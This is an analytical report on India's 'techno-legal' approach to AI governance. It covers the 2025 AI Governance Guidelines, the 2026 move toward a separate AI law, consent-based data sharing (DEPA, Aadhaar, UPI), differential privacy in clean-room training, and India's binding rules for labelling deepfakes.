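# India's techno-legal approach to AI governance

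## What the techno-legal approach says, and its changing relation to new law

India's data protection law generally forbids companies from processing personal data without consent. A regulator can enforce that rule by investigating companies and penalising those that break it. Engineers can also build the rule into the software that moves the data. India's financial sector has a data-sharing system that works this way. A company requesting someone's data must present an electronic record of that person's consent. Without a valid record, the cryptographic exchange fails and no data moves, according to iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* (2025), a post by volunteers of the Indian technology policy group that helped design the system.

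Indian officials use the term "techno-legal" for regulation that builds legal requirements into the design of a technical system, so that the system enforces them or records whether they were met. The idea comes from India's digital public infrastructure (DPI), the shared digital systems on which public and private services run. The best known are Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payment system. When the government extended the idea to artificial intelligence in 2025, it also judged that India did not yet need a separate AI law. Officials abandoned that judgement during 2026, but they still use "techno-legal" to describe the regulation they are planning.

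The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on AI policy. The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the government on science and technology, and his office has written much of the techno-legal doctrine. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, funds computing power, datasets, models and safety tools. Under the Mission, the government set up an AI Safety Institute, which does research, drafts standards and tests systems but leaves enforcement to sector regulators.

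### Three documents in a year

The approach developed over three texts, and some of the same people worked on the first two. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI under the Principal Scientific Adviser. The group formed a subcommittee on AI governance. Its members included Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, Debjani Ghosh of the government think tank NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions.

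In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to work through the responses. Ravindran chaired it, and the other members were Ghosh, Sharad Sharma, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan and several officials. The committee wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which MeitY released on 5 November 2025 as a non-binding document. LexisNexis reported that the earlier draft concentrated on minimising the risks of AI, while the final text promotes innovation with guardrails and leaves out much of the NITI Aayog and OECD groundwork that the draft had relied on.

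The third text is a white paper, "Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework", which the Principal Scientific Adviser's office released on 23 January 2026, as IANS reported in *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance* (2026). Its definition is wider than the committee's. According to a summary by NEXT IAS, an Indian training institute, the approach includes legal instruments and regulatory oversight as well as technical enforcement, and brings all three into "the design and operation of AI systems".

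The law firm summary AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"* (2026) lists four pillars on which the white paper's framework stands:

- standardised, automated checks
- accountability that an outsider can measure through audit trails
- low-cost compliance by way of public digital infrastructure
- readiness for future technology

The framework then follows an AI system through five stages: data collection, data protection, model training, "safe inference" (the running of a trained model) and "trusted agents" (systems that take actions for a user). It starts this early because, the white paper argues, bias and privacy violations become extremely difficult to correct once developers have trained a model or deployed it at scale. The white paper also observes, as DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* (2026) recounts, that Indian provisions on impersonation,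 obscenity and defamation mostly apply after the harm has occurred. Independent Directors Databank (2026) summarises the same argument as a case against relying on traditional "command-and-control" law for systems that adapt, spread quickly and cross borders.

The white paper acknowledges that many of the tools are immature, lack common standards and have no formal legal recognition, DT Next reported. If no statute or regulator recognises an automated compliance check, passing it does not settle whether a company obeyed the law.

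### What the Guidelines mean by "techno-legal"

In the Guidelines' section on risk mitigation, the drafting committee defined a techno-legal approach as one that "uses technology architectures to embed legal requirements directly into system design", which makes regulatory principles "automatically enforceable in practice". The definition ends with the phrase "digital architecture enforces what law requires".

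That phrase comes almost word for word from the iSPIRT post's "one underlying philosophy: architecture enforces what law requires". The committee's endnotes cite the post and date it to 3 September 2025, two months before MeitY released the Guidelines. They also cite an essay by Matthan, *The Zone of Mischief* (2024). So a group that argues for techno-legal regulation supplied the government's working definition, and one of the group's founders sat on the committee that adopted it, which means the post and the Guidelines are not two independent endorsements.

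The committee adopted only part of iSPIRT's case. The iSPIRT volunteers call techno-legal regulation "the only practicable and scalable way to regulate AI effectively". For risks that nobody can list in advance, they propose a mixture of roughly 80 per cent technology and 20 per cent human work, which regulators would revise as failures come to light. Matthan had published reservations about this programme in January 2025, especially about using technical records to assign liability. The text that he and Sharad Sharma both worked on is much more modest. It encourages techno-legal measures "to buttress existing policy choices, regulatory instruments, and voluntary measures".

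The Guidelines attach similar conditions. As a general rule, the committee wanted techno-legal measures only where a clear regulatory objective exists, such as data protection or non-discrimination, and where the measure is likely to benefit a large number of people. It added that the measures "tend to be most effective when they have been previously tested". This falls short of a requirement, since the committee named no test, pass mark or body to do the checking. The committee set a stricter version of the first condition in its guidance to regulators, who should encourage techno-legal methods for objectives such as privacy, fairness or transparency where the relevant policy measures are already in place.

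The committee expected the measures to help establish where content came from, protect privacy during AI development, and make automated decisions that affect life or livelihood more transparent. It also worked through one example, an adaptation of India's consent-based data-sharing design to AI training, and acknowledged its weaknesses. The privacy technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, and controls on training data do little to limit how people use the finished model. The committee therefore asked for algorithmic audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules for high-risk uses alongside the tool.

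The term "techno-legal" is used loosely. Its definition includes automatic enforcement, which the consent check in a data exchange provides by withholding data unless there is consent. But in its advice to industry, the committee also lists algorithmic auditing systems and automated bias detection under "techno-legal solutions". A bias detector measures how a system treats different groups, and someone still has to decide whether a difference is unlawful and act on it. The iSPIRT volunteers are stricter than the government. They write that "tools don't meet the bar of techno-legal" and keep the term for mechanisms that reliably guarantee certain properties. They also say that a policy can be automated so long as its rules are unambiguous and computable. Under the government's broader usage, some techno-legal measures enforce rules, while others only produce evidence.

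### The separate claim that India needed no AI law

Commentary often treats two claims made together in 2025 as one position. The claims are that software can help carry out legal requirements and that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. The Guidelines present them as separate points with different grounds. They base the case for the tools on what software can verify, and the case against a new statute on the reach of existing law "given the current assessment of risks".

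To support the second claim, the committee said that the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code cover impersonation by deepfake, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers training on personal data without consent, and the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 covers misleading claims about an AI service. For discrimination by a recruitment tool, it pointed to statutes on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste atrocities.

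Officials gave three kinds of reasons for the overall policy. One was scale. The committee expected automated mechanisms in shared digital infrastructure to reach very large numbers of users and reduce administrative work. The iSPIRT volunteers said more bluntly that India has 1.4 billion people and lacks the "thousands of judges" and "armies of auditors" that ordinary enforcement of AI rules would require.

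The cost of compliance was another reason. The committee advised regulators to require licences and approvals only where they found them necessary. Officials also feared slowing the industry down. LexisNexis quotes Ravindran as saying that the committee avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want to produce "something that throttles AI adoption in India". S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, still took this position on 16 December 2025. Singh reported in *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (2025) that the government was unlikely to bring in a standalone law at this stage and would use data protection and intellectual property law instead.

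The argument from scale supports using tools, but it is a poor argument against a statute, because software can only carry out a requirement that somebody has already specified. The iSPIRT volunteers concede this when they discuss fairness, saying that their system would apply "specific, measurable requirements that regulators and courts have already defined". Engineers therefore have no requirement to build in where the law is missing or unclear.

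The committee itself had found several such places. It noted that AI models that analyse radiology scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so enable unlawful sex selection, and it asked for a review of the statute on prenatal diagnosis. It also found the Information Technology Act unclear on how its categories apply to AI. The Act gives "intermediaries", companies that merely carry other people's material, immunity for unlawful content so long as they do not select the recipient or modify the data. The committee thought this immunity would probably not extend to many systems that generate content themselves. It recommended amending the Act to settle how the law classifies AI systems, what duties apply to them and who is liable.

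Even in November 2025, the committee favored several amendments soon but no separate law for now. Its action plan placed legal amendments in the medium term and new laws for emerging risks in the long term.

### Tools, voluntary measures and enforceable rights

Critics of the Guidelines focused on what a person can do after being harmed. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* objected that the committee seemed to recommend graded penalties while also warning against accountability measures that stifle innovation, and then turned directly to self-regulation. On this reading, neither a company's voluntary commitment nor a technical safeguard it chose for itself gives a rejected job or loan applicant grounds to sue.

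The government's own publications accept most of the premises. *India AI Governance Guidelines*, a February 2026 backgrounder from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), acknowledged that current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability". It added that the division of liability among developers, deployers and users was not clear enough, and that users often have no accessible way to complain. Relatedly, the white paper distinguishes the users of an AI system from its "subjects", as AMLEGALS notes. Someone whose welfare claim is rejected by an automated system may never have used the system or agreed to its terms, and the white paper calls for specific protections for people in that position.

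The committee had replies to this criticism. Existing law already binds AI companies, and the committee asked regulators to enforce it promptly and consistently. It recommended making complaint channels mandatory, and left room for new individual rights, such as a right to move one's data between services, if current rules prove too weak. It also described voluntary measures as a first stage that would produce evidence about what works. As the industry matures, regulators could make some of these measures mandatory baseline requirements. In the meantime, the committee relied on published transparency reports, outside audits and monitoring by competitors, and suggested that MeitY might issue a compliance schedule within 9 to 12 months.

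Court cases from the summer of 2026 partly support this reply, since they show that existing rights protected people who were able to go to court. Shivangi Nadkarni, an executive at the Indian firm Persistent Systems, describes several of these cases in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, her monthly column for a privacy professionals' association. In July, without relying on an AI statute, the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts containing deepfakes or morphed images of a member of Parliament, and the Madras High Court told police to investigate the circulation of morphed images of a private citizen (Nadkarni, 2026). In August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes of a cabinet minister, but it also asked why the platforms had no effective process that would spare victims a lawsuit (Nadkarni, August 2026).

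iSPIRT's volunteers would argue that people who cannot afford lawyers gain little from a right that only a court can enforce, and that a system that blocks the violation in advance protects them without a lawsuit. That seems right for harms that software can recognise and stop, but it leaves out cases in which the software misses the harm or causes it. Someone harmed in such a case needs a named party to hold responsible and a legal ground for doing so, and the law was still unsettled on both points. Nadkarni reports that when the opposition politician Manish Tewari asked in Parliament whether chatbots count as intermediaries, the junior minister Jitin Prasada answered that it depends on the service, its functions and the applicable provisions. The committee had raised the same question the previous November.

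### The turn towards legislation in 2026

The first signs of a change came in spring 2026. In April the government formed the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body similar to the one the drafting committee had recommended. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group was set to argue for a unified legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models and chatbots.

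On 9 June, Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) carried an interview in which Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, indicated that India may need new legislation because its information technology law predates the rise of AI. Nadkarni thought this seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance, and wondered whether the new provisions might become part of a long-planned overhaul of the Information Technology Act.

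Krishnan followed on 3 July. "We have used the IT rules and other provisions of existing law," he said, but "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation." He said existing provisions had been adequate for the first concerns, such as deepfakes, and that he and the minister had always said they would consider regulation when the time was right. He declined to give a date, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026), because his ministry can prepare a draft but does not control the timing of legislation. Six days later he said the government would begin consulting stakeholders and drafting.

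Krishnan's claim of continuity fits the text of the Guidelines, because the committee had tied its view to "this stage" and to the current assessment of risks. The speed of the move toward a new law is harder to reconcile with that claim. The action plan listed new laws as a long-term measure, yet MeitY was preparing to draft one eight months after publishing the plan. Vaishnaw's point about the age of the Information Technology Act cannot explain this speed, because the committee had made the same point in 2025 and concluded that amendments would be enough.

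A changed view of the risks is the likelier explanation, and cyberattacks may have had much to do with it. Nadkarni reports that the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until 30 June 2026 to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as "the most important point". In IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he discusses both deepfakes and cyberattacks and says that industry must take primary responsibility for dealing with them. He went further on 23 October at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports him saying that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold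 at which India should come up with a law.

Cyber risk may be driving the change, but it also poses a problem for the techno-legal approach. The committee had singled out proof of a file's origin, privacy in training and transparency in automated decisions as uses for techno-legal measures. These do little to stop an attacker who uses a capable model to break into a bank.

Vaishnaw nonetheless presented the planned regulation as techno-legal. On 8 October he argued that AI cannot be governed through legislation alone and that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution". Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described the coming paper as the foundation of India's "techno-legal regulatory framework". The term's meaning had already been broadening. In the body of the Guidelines it means measures that support other rules, but in the preface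 the Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, already describes a "techno-legal framework" supported by voluntary measures. By February PIB was applying the term to the Guidelines as a whole. In October it came to cover a future statute and whatever technology would help implement it.

The wider meaning removes the apparent conflict between the techno-legal approach and new legislation, but it also makes the label much less informative. A statute could require companies to install particular tools, treat the use of an approved tool as proof of compliance, or create rights for individuals and leave the engineering to companies. All three could be called techno-legal, but they would distribute power and liability very differently. Officials have not said which they intend. The consultation paper might have given a first indication, but it was not published on schedule. Hindustan Times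 reported on 6 December 2026 that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of global concern over AI and encryption (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

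## Consent and privacy controls, from Aadhaar to AI training data

The case for techno-legal AI regulation relies heavily on systems India has already built. In his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, S. Krishnan described platforms such as Aadhaar and UPI as a "globally replicable model". Sharad Sharma compared the October 2026 launch of MeitY's handbook on data for AI training with the announcement of UPI in February 2016, according to webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). The older systems enforce some rules automatically, but each checks something narrower than the privacy or honesty that officials want from it.

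### Aadhaar and UPI

Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. If every bank, phone company and welfare office stored that number, anyone holding two of their databases could match the records. In 2018 the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, added two controls. Residents can generate a virtual ID, a temporary number they can share instead of the real one and replace at will. The authority also gives many agencies a token in place of the number. Each of these agencies always receives the same token for the same person, so it can spot duplicate accounts, but different agencies receive different tokens, so they cannot link their records by comparing tokens. iSPIRT's volunteers cite this design as evidence that a system can be auditable without making people easy to track.

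The protection is incomplete because agencies that also collect names and phone numbers can use those to match records, and the authority lets some agencies receive the full number. The white paper advises building safeguards in from the start, but these controls came about eight years after the first Aadhaar numbers were issued, when many organisations had already stored the original numbers.

UPI builds its rules into the messages that banks and payment apps exchange. To pay someone, a user enters a PIN on a phone linked to their bank account. The app passes on the encrypted PIN, and the bank checks it before moving any money. If an app skipped this step, the bank would not release the funds, so no inspector has to check that each app follows it. UPI handled more than 20 billion transactions in August 2025, the first month it passed that mark.

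A correct PIN shows that someone authorised a payment, not that they understood it. Fraudsters exploited a feature that let one user send another a request for money, which the recipient approved by entering a PIN. The National Payments Corporation of India, which operates UPI, ended such requests between individuals in October 2025. Supporters of techno-legal regulation can fairly call this a success because one rule change reached every app, but people first had to notice the fraud and decide which rule to change.

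### One loan applicant's data

Account aggregators are companies that the Reserve Bank licenses to carry financial data between institutions. They were the first working version of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). iSPIRT conceived DEPA in 2016, NITI Aayog published a draft in 2020, and the aggregators launched in 2021, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*.

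Suppose a shopkeeper applies for a loan and the lender wants six months of her bank statements. She registers with an aggregator and links her account, confirming the link with a one-time code from her bank. The lender sends a request through the aggregator, listing the data it wants, the purpose, how often it will fetch the data, how long it will keep them and when the permission ends. If she approves, the aggregator creates a digitally signed consent token containing those terms and sends it to the bank and the lender.

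The lender then requests the statements and cites the token. The bank checks the signature, confirms the consent is still active and compares the request with the agreed terms. If a check fails, the bank sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts the statements so that only the lender can read them, and the aggregator relays the file without being able to open it.

The shopkeeper can later revoke her consent in the aggregator's app, and the bank will refuse further requests under that token, but the lender keeps the statements it already has. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* acknowledges that neither the user nor the bank has any "technical visibility" into what happens next. The lender might mine her spending habits to sell her other products, or keep the statements for too long. Her token specifies a purpose and a retention period, but after the transfer, compliance depends only on the law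 and the lender's own restraint.

By September 2025, about 112 million users had linked accounts to the aggregator system, according to India's finance ministry, and institutions had made about 2.2 billion accounts available for sharing. These figures indicate wide adoption but do not measure how many people read the terms they approve or how many lenders delete data on time.

### The Jharkhand ration trial

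Food rations provide much better evidence of what happens when a technical check decides whether people get what they are entitled to. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the introduction of Aadhaar fingerprint checks in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Ration shops there sell subsidised grain to eligible households, and some shopkeepers diverted part of it. The economists arranged for the state to introduce the checks first in randomly chosen sub-districts, in an experiment covering 132 sub-districts and about 15 million beneficiaries.

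On their own, the checks did not reduce leakage, the grain that the government supplied but households never received. They slightly raised the cost of collecting rations for the average household. Beneficiaries who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number with the programme received 10 per cent less. The checks probably failed to cut leakage because much of the theft involved shopkeepers handing over too little grain, which they could still do after identifying a customer correctly.

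Leakage fell later, when officials began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left and subtracted that amount from its new supply. Where the shopkeeper had already sold that grain, households bore part of the loss. Corruption fell during the reforms, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point. The evidence for this later stage is weaker than the randomised results because it comes from a natural experiment. The economists mostly blamed the way officials managed the transition, which suggests that a more careful one could have kept much of the saving with less harm to beneficiaries.

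The trial tested identity checks, so its numbers do not apply to consent tokens, but the same design problem does. A system that refuses by default treats a broken reader or a missing registration the same way as fraud. In data sharing this usually delays a loan, while in Jharkhand it left families without their grain.

### The laws behind the systems

The government began issuing Aadhaar numbers in 2010 on executive authority, and Parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016. In August 2017, a nine-judge bench of the Supreme Court upheld privacy as a fundamental right in the Puttaswamy case (Madgula 2026, *India's DPDP Act*). The court applied that right to Aadhaar the following year, upholding the system's use for welfare but striking down the provision that had let private companies require Aadhaar authentication. Virtual IDs could limit what a company learned from authentication,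 but whether the company was entitled to require it was a legal question.

UPI operates under the Payment and Settlement Systems Act of 2007, which gives the Reserve Bank power over payment systems. The Reserve Bank regulates account aggregators under directions it issued in 2016. These precedents therefore support the claim that software can carry out rules inside a regulated system, but offer little support for doing without the regulation.

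DEPA for AI training has a less settled legal base. MeitY published the rules for the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in November 2025, but companies have until May 2027 to comply in full, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *India's DPDPA and AI*. The Act also lets the state process some personal data without consent, and a consent check would not protect people in those cases. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) assesses this power against the constitutional principle of proportionality.

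The committee that drafted the Guidelines was also unsure how far the Act's research exception covers AI development and whether limits on reusing data for new purposes are compatible with modern AI. It thought that some answers might require amendments. In a chapter proposing DEPA training, Sundaram, Vaswani and colleagues said a techno-legal approach was needed "in addition to such privacy laws".

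### How DEPA works for AI training

A loan application concerns one person's records, but a developer training a model needs records from thousands of people, often held by several institutions. iSPIRT illustrates the training design with three drug companies that have each run trials on a few hundred patients with the same rare disease. None has enough data for a good model, and none wants to show its data to the others. The process runs as follows:

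1. The companies sign electronic contracts that set out what each contributes, the permitted uses, the privacy limits and any payment.
2. Each company encrypts its data and uploads them to a clean room, an isolated computing environment that relies on special processor hardware to keep out even the machine's owner.
3. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which code the clean room is running. Only if the security and contract checks succeed can the clean room decrypt the data.
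4. The code combines the datasets and trains the model, using privacy techniques that limit what the model can reveal about any patient.
5. The trained model and the logs leave the clean room, and only the authorised developer can decrypt the model. The patient data do not leave.

Ajay Kumar Sood's summary, as webindia123 quotes it, is that "the model travels to the data, rather than the data travelling to the model". But in the drug company example, the data also travel, in encrypted form. Each company keeps control over the conditions for decryption, so the protection of its data depends on the hardware and the keys.

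That dependence matters most when an interested party hosts the machine. iSPIRT says that in its related system for running trained models, the company using the data cannot observe it, even if that company hosts the computation. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD processors with a cheap device attached to the memory. The attack requires physical access, which a host has. A contract could reduce the risk by requiring a neutral host, though the companies would then have to trust the host's staff.

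### What differential privacy guarantees

Keeping the raw data inside the clean room is not enough, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. iSPIRT notes that attackers have extracted real names, phone numbers and private medical discussions from trained models. DEPA's main defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. A computation M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

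Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, which comes from the random noise M adds. D could be the trial data with one patient included, and D′ the same data without her. S could be all the models that would lead an insurer to guess she has the disease. The constant e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) measures the privacy loss, so a smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which engineers normally set far below one divided by the number of people in the data. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so it limits changes in both directions.

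A privacy budget caps the total loss over repeated computations. Under basic composition, the simplest accounting rule, the ε values add up, so ten computations at ε = 0.1 use a total budget of 1. If δ = 0, including one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If an outcome has a 10 per cent chance without the patient's data, including the data could raise that to at most about 27 per cent after all ten computations, compared with about 11 per cent after one. Once the budget runs out, the guarantee holds only if the clean room blocks further work on that data.

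The iSPIRT volunteers overstate the protection when they write that privacy budgets "will prevent individual contributions from being traced". A budget only limits the risk, and how much it does so depends on the chosen value of ε. At ε = 5 the factor is about 148, which protects very little. Engineers must also decide what counts as one person's data. If a hospital stores a patient's five visits as five records, and the engineers set ε = 1 for each record, the factor for the patient as a whole is again e^5, or about 148. To judge how well differential privacy protected people, a regulator needs to know both the value of ε and whether it applies to a record or a person.

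Differential privacy protects people from the consequences of contributing their own data, but even a small ε does not prevent harm from what other people's data imply about them. If a credit model learns that farmers in a certain district often default, a farmer there may be refused a loan whether or not his own records were in the training data.

Privacy technology can also lower a model's performance, as the committee admits. A common training method limits how much each record can change the model, then adds noise to hide the influence that remains. Useful patterns survive this fairly well when there are millions of records, but the same noise can obscure them when each company has only a few hundred patients, as in iSPIRT's example. The loss in performance is therefore greatest for rare diseases, where the case for pooling data is strongest.

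### The 2026 Handbook and the evidence so far

Krishnan unveiled the DEPA for AI Training Handbook at a roundtable in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, as Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) reported that evening. MeitY's official release followed on 31 October. In it, MeitY promised that institutions could trace the origin, permissions and use of data throughout training, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026).

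The Handbook is a draft that MeitY prepared with iSPIRT. It describes a "Data Deadlock" in which hospitals, banks and public agencies hold useful data but see more risk than benefit in sharing it. It rejects simply deleting names and ID numbers, because others can often still work out who the records describe and because the deletions make the data less useful. It also estimates that AI built on such data could be worth $500 billion to the Indian economy by 2030, a projection that is not based on any trial of the framework. The Handbook's other large figure, ₹20–25 trillion, is the size of the credit gap for small businesses, not an estimate of how much of that gap DEPA could close.

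Pilots in finance and healthcare are still being planned, according to *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026). Vaishnaw had said in July that the government was considering another pilot, of sector-specific data trusts at IIT Hyderabad (IANS, *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad*, 2026). The training software already exists, and iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* describes demonstration scenarios for developers to try, including finding brain tumours in MRI scans and predicting credit defaults. Support for fine-tuning large language models was still on iSPIRT's list of planned features.

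iSPIRT has published results from live use only for DEPA Private Inferencing, the related system for running trained models. A financial technology company sends encrypted customer details to a clean room that holds a commercial bank's customer list, and receives a yes or no on whether the customer already has an account there. iSPIRT reports more than 2 million such checks in the first two weeks, with 99 per cent of them taking less than a tenth of a second. So clean rooms can handle a simple query at commercial speed. Training a model on pooled medical records is a much harder job, and speed says nothing about whether the privacy protections would withstand an attack.

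Critics questioned the Handbook's novelty, its treatment of consent and its benefits for the people whose data is used. They noted that Finland and Britain already have secure data environments. iSPIRT replied that the Handbook's value comes from combining known parts under standard contracts, and cited a brain tumour study in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating legal agreements. The argument is reasonable, and the planned pilots could test it by measuring how long each project takes from first request to first training run.

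On consent, iSPIRT cited a Canadian stroke registry that asked every patient for permission. In-hospital mortality was 6.9 per cent among those who consented and 21.7 per cent among the rest, so the registry missed many of the sickest patients. The example shows convincingly that requiring individual consent can badly skew medical data, but not that a clean room is a lawful substitute. In iSPIRT's own drug example, patients had consented only to the use of their data by the company running their trial, and many could no longer be reached. Encrypting the data does not give two other companies permission to use it. Parliament or a regulator would have to decide that such use is lawful, perhaps on condition that developers use a clean room and a low ε.

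The critics' complaint about benefits is harder for iSPIRT to answer. The Handbook proposes data collaboratives, organisations that could bargain on behalf of contributors and share out the income. iSPIRT expects most to be for-profit businesses and says the infrastructure does not mandate any one business model. The software can calculate royalties for patients but does not require anyone to pay them.

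### After the model leaves the clean room

The committee's other concession, about the use of finished models, follows from the design. Once the authorised developer has decrypted a model, they can copy it or reuse it for another purpose. A lender could take a model trained to widen access to credit and use it to find desperate customers for expensive loans. The electronic contract may forbid this, but the clean room can no longer prevent it.

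iSPIRT's volunteers accept that current technology may be unable to enforce limits on the use and collection of data in advance. They reply that engineers can build ways to check for violations afterwards, which they call "challenging but doable", with records that track how data are used. This is a sensible fallback, but it gives up much of the original promise. Someone has to examine the records, decide whether a use broke the rules and impose a penalty, and iSPIRT's main argument for techno-legal regulation was that India lacks the auditors and judges for such work. A developer who runs a copied model on a private machine may leave no record to examine.

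Withdrawing consent is harder still. The shopkeeper can stop her bank from sending next month's statement, but iSPIRT acknowledges that a single record's influence spreads across a trained model's parameters, and that removing it reliably means retraining the model from scratch, which could cost millions of dollars. Differential privacy eases the problem, because a low ε means that her record had little influence to begin with, but this won't satisfy her if she objects to the model's purpose.

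## Labels, watermarks and deepfake detection

Labelling AI-generated media is a legal duty in India, whereas following the draft DEPA for AI training is voluntary. Since 20 February 2026, Indian rules have required online services to label realistic AI-generated video and audio and to attach identifying data where feasible. The largest platforms must also use technical measures to check whether users have disclosed such material. A company that fails in these duties can lose its immunity for unlawful content that its users post, so errors in the technology can have legal consequences.

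### What each technique can show

A visible label is an on-screen notice or, in an audio file, a spoken disclosure. Anyone can understand it without special software. It shows only that the uploader, the AI service or the platform has classified the material as AI-generated, so it is only as reliable as that classification.

Content provenance is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Software that follows the standard records which tool made or edited the file, computes a short code from the file's contents, and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the contents have changed since. Each new edit adds an entry and preserves the earlier ones, according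 to C2PA's *Content Credentials*. A valid signature does not prove that a video shows a real event, since people can also sign a recording of a staged one.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound that people do not notice but matching software can find. It often survives the compression that strips attached data from a file, and it can carry an identifier that links to the full provenance record. However, a platform can read only the watermarks its software supports.

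Detectors are used for files that carry no marks. They are models trained on genuine and synthetic examples to find statistical traces of AI generation. A detector produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a clip counts as fake. The score is an estimate, whereas a signature check gives a definite result.

### One video from creation to complaint

Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which a government minister recommends an investment scheme. If he uses a commercial AI service that follows all the rules, the video starts out with a visible label, a signed record and a watermark. But he can remove all three, or run a model on his own computer that adds none of them. C2PA, a standard for signed records, is opt-in.

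He then uploads the video to a large platform and declares that it is not AI-generated. The platform looks for a provenance record, which an editing or messaging app may have removed, and for any watermarks it can read. If it finds neither, it has learned very little, because most genuine videos have neither. The decision then depends on the detector. If the detector misses the fake, the video appears without a label, and some viewers may take its absence as a sign that the video is real.

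The minister's office complains that the video impersonates him. This is useful evidence because the minister knows whether he recorded it. The platform now has two hours to remove the video, but copies may already be on other services. Platforms can look for copies by fingerprinting, which computes a compact description of the content and so does not depend on any mark. The matches are inexact, and a heavily edited copy may go undetected.

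### What the drafting committee recommended

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* call deepfakes a "growing menace" that requires immediate action. They describe watermarks and other unique identifiers as a popular way to establish whether AI made or changed a file, and name C2PA as an industry standard built on the same principle. They also discuss tools that trace harmful content to a particular AI model, but acknowledge that malicious users can bypass such tools and that tracing content can threaten citizens' privacy.

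It mainly proposed a committee of experts from government, industry, universities and standards bodies to develop global standards for content authentication. Standard-setting bodies would then rigorously test the proposed measures. It also wanted a new AI Governance Group to review Indian law on the subject and advise MeitY on technical tools and, if necessary, further legal measures.

Under the recommendation, the experts should also focus on "certifying information as genuine". This is promising because it doesn't rely on the fraudster's cooperation. A minister's office could sign its real videos, and a newsroom could check the signature before broadcasting one. Certification would help less with a bystander's recording of police violence, since the bystander may have an old phone or good reasons to stay anonymous.

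MeitY published draft labelling rules in October 2025 without waiting for the standards. The comment period closed on 6 November, the day after the ministry released the Guidelines. MeitY issued the final rules in February 2026, two months before the government formed its inter-ministerial AI group.

### The binding rules

The rules amend the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which set out what online intermediaries must do to keep their legal immunity. They apply to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way "likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this definition excludes AI-generated text. It also excludes routine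 editing, good-faith preparation of documents and improvements to accessibility, provided they do not materially change the content or create false records.

A service that enables users to make or spread synthetic material has several duties:

- It must label lawful synthetic material prominently, with a spoken disclosure for audio.
- Where technically feasible, it must embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. SCC Online (2026) lists the accompanying ban on removing labels or metadata.
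- It must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or sharing unlawful synthetic material. This category includes child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who did not consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events.
- It must warn users about the consequences of breaking the rules at least once every three months.

Before publishing an upload, social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic and use suitable technical measures to check the answer. If the user or the check confirms that the material is synthetic, the platform must label it, according to the government portal Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*. A platform that knowingly permits or fails to act on unlawful synthetic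 material counts as having failed in its duties.

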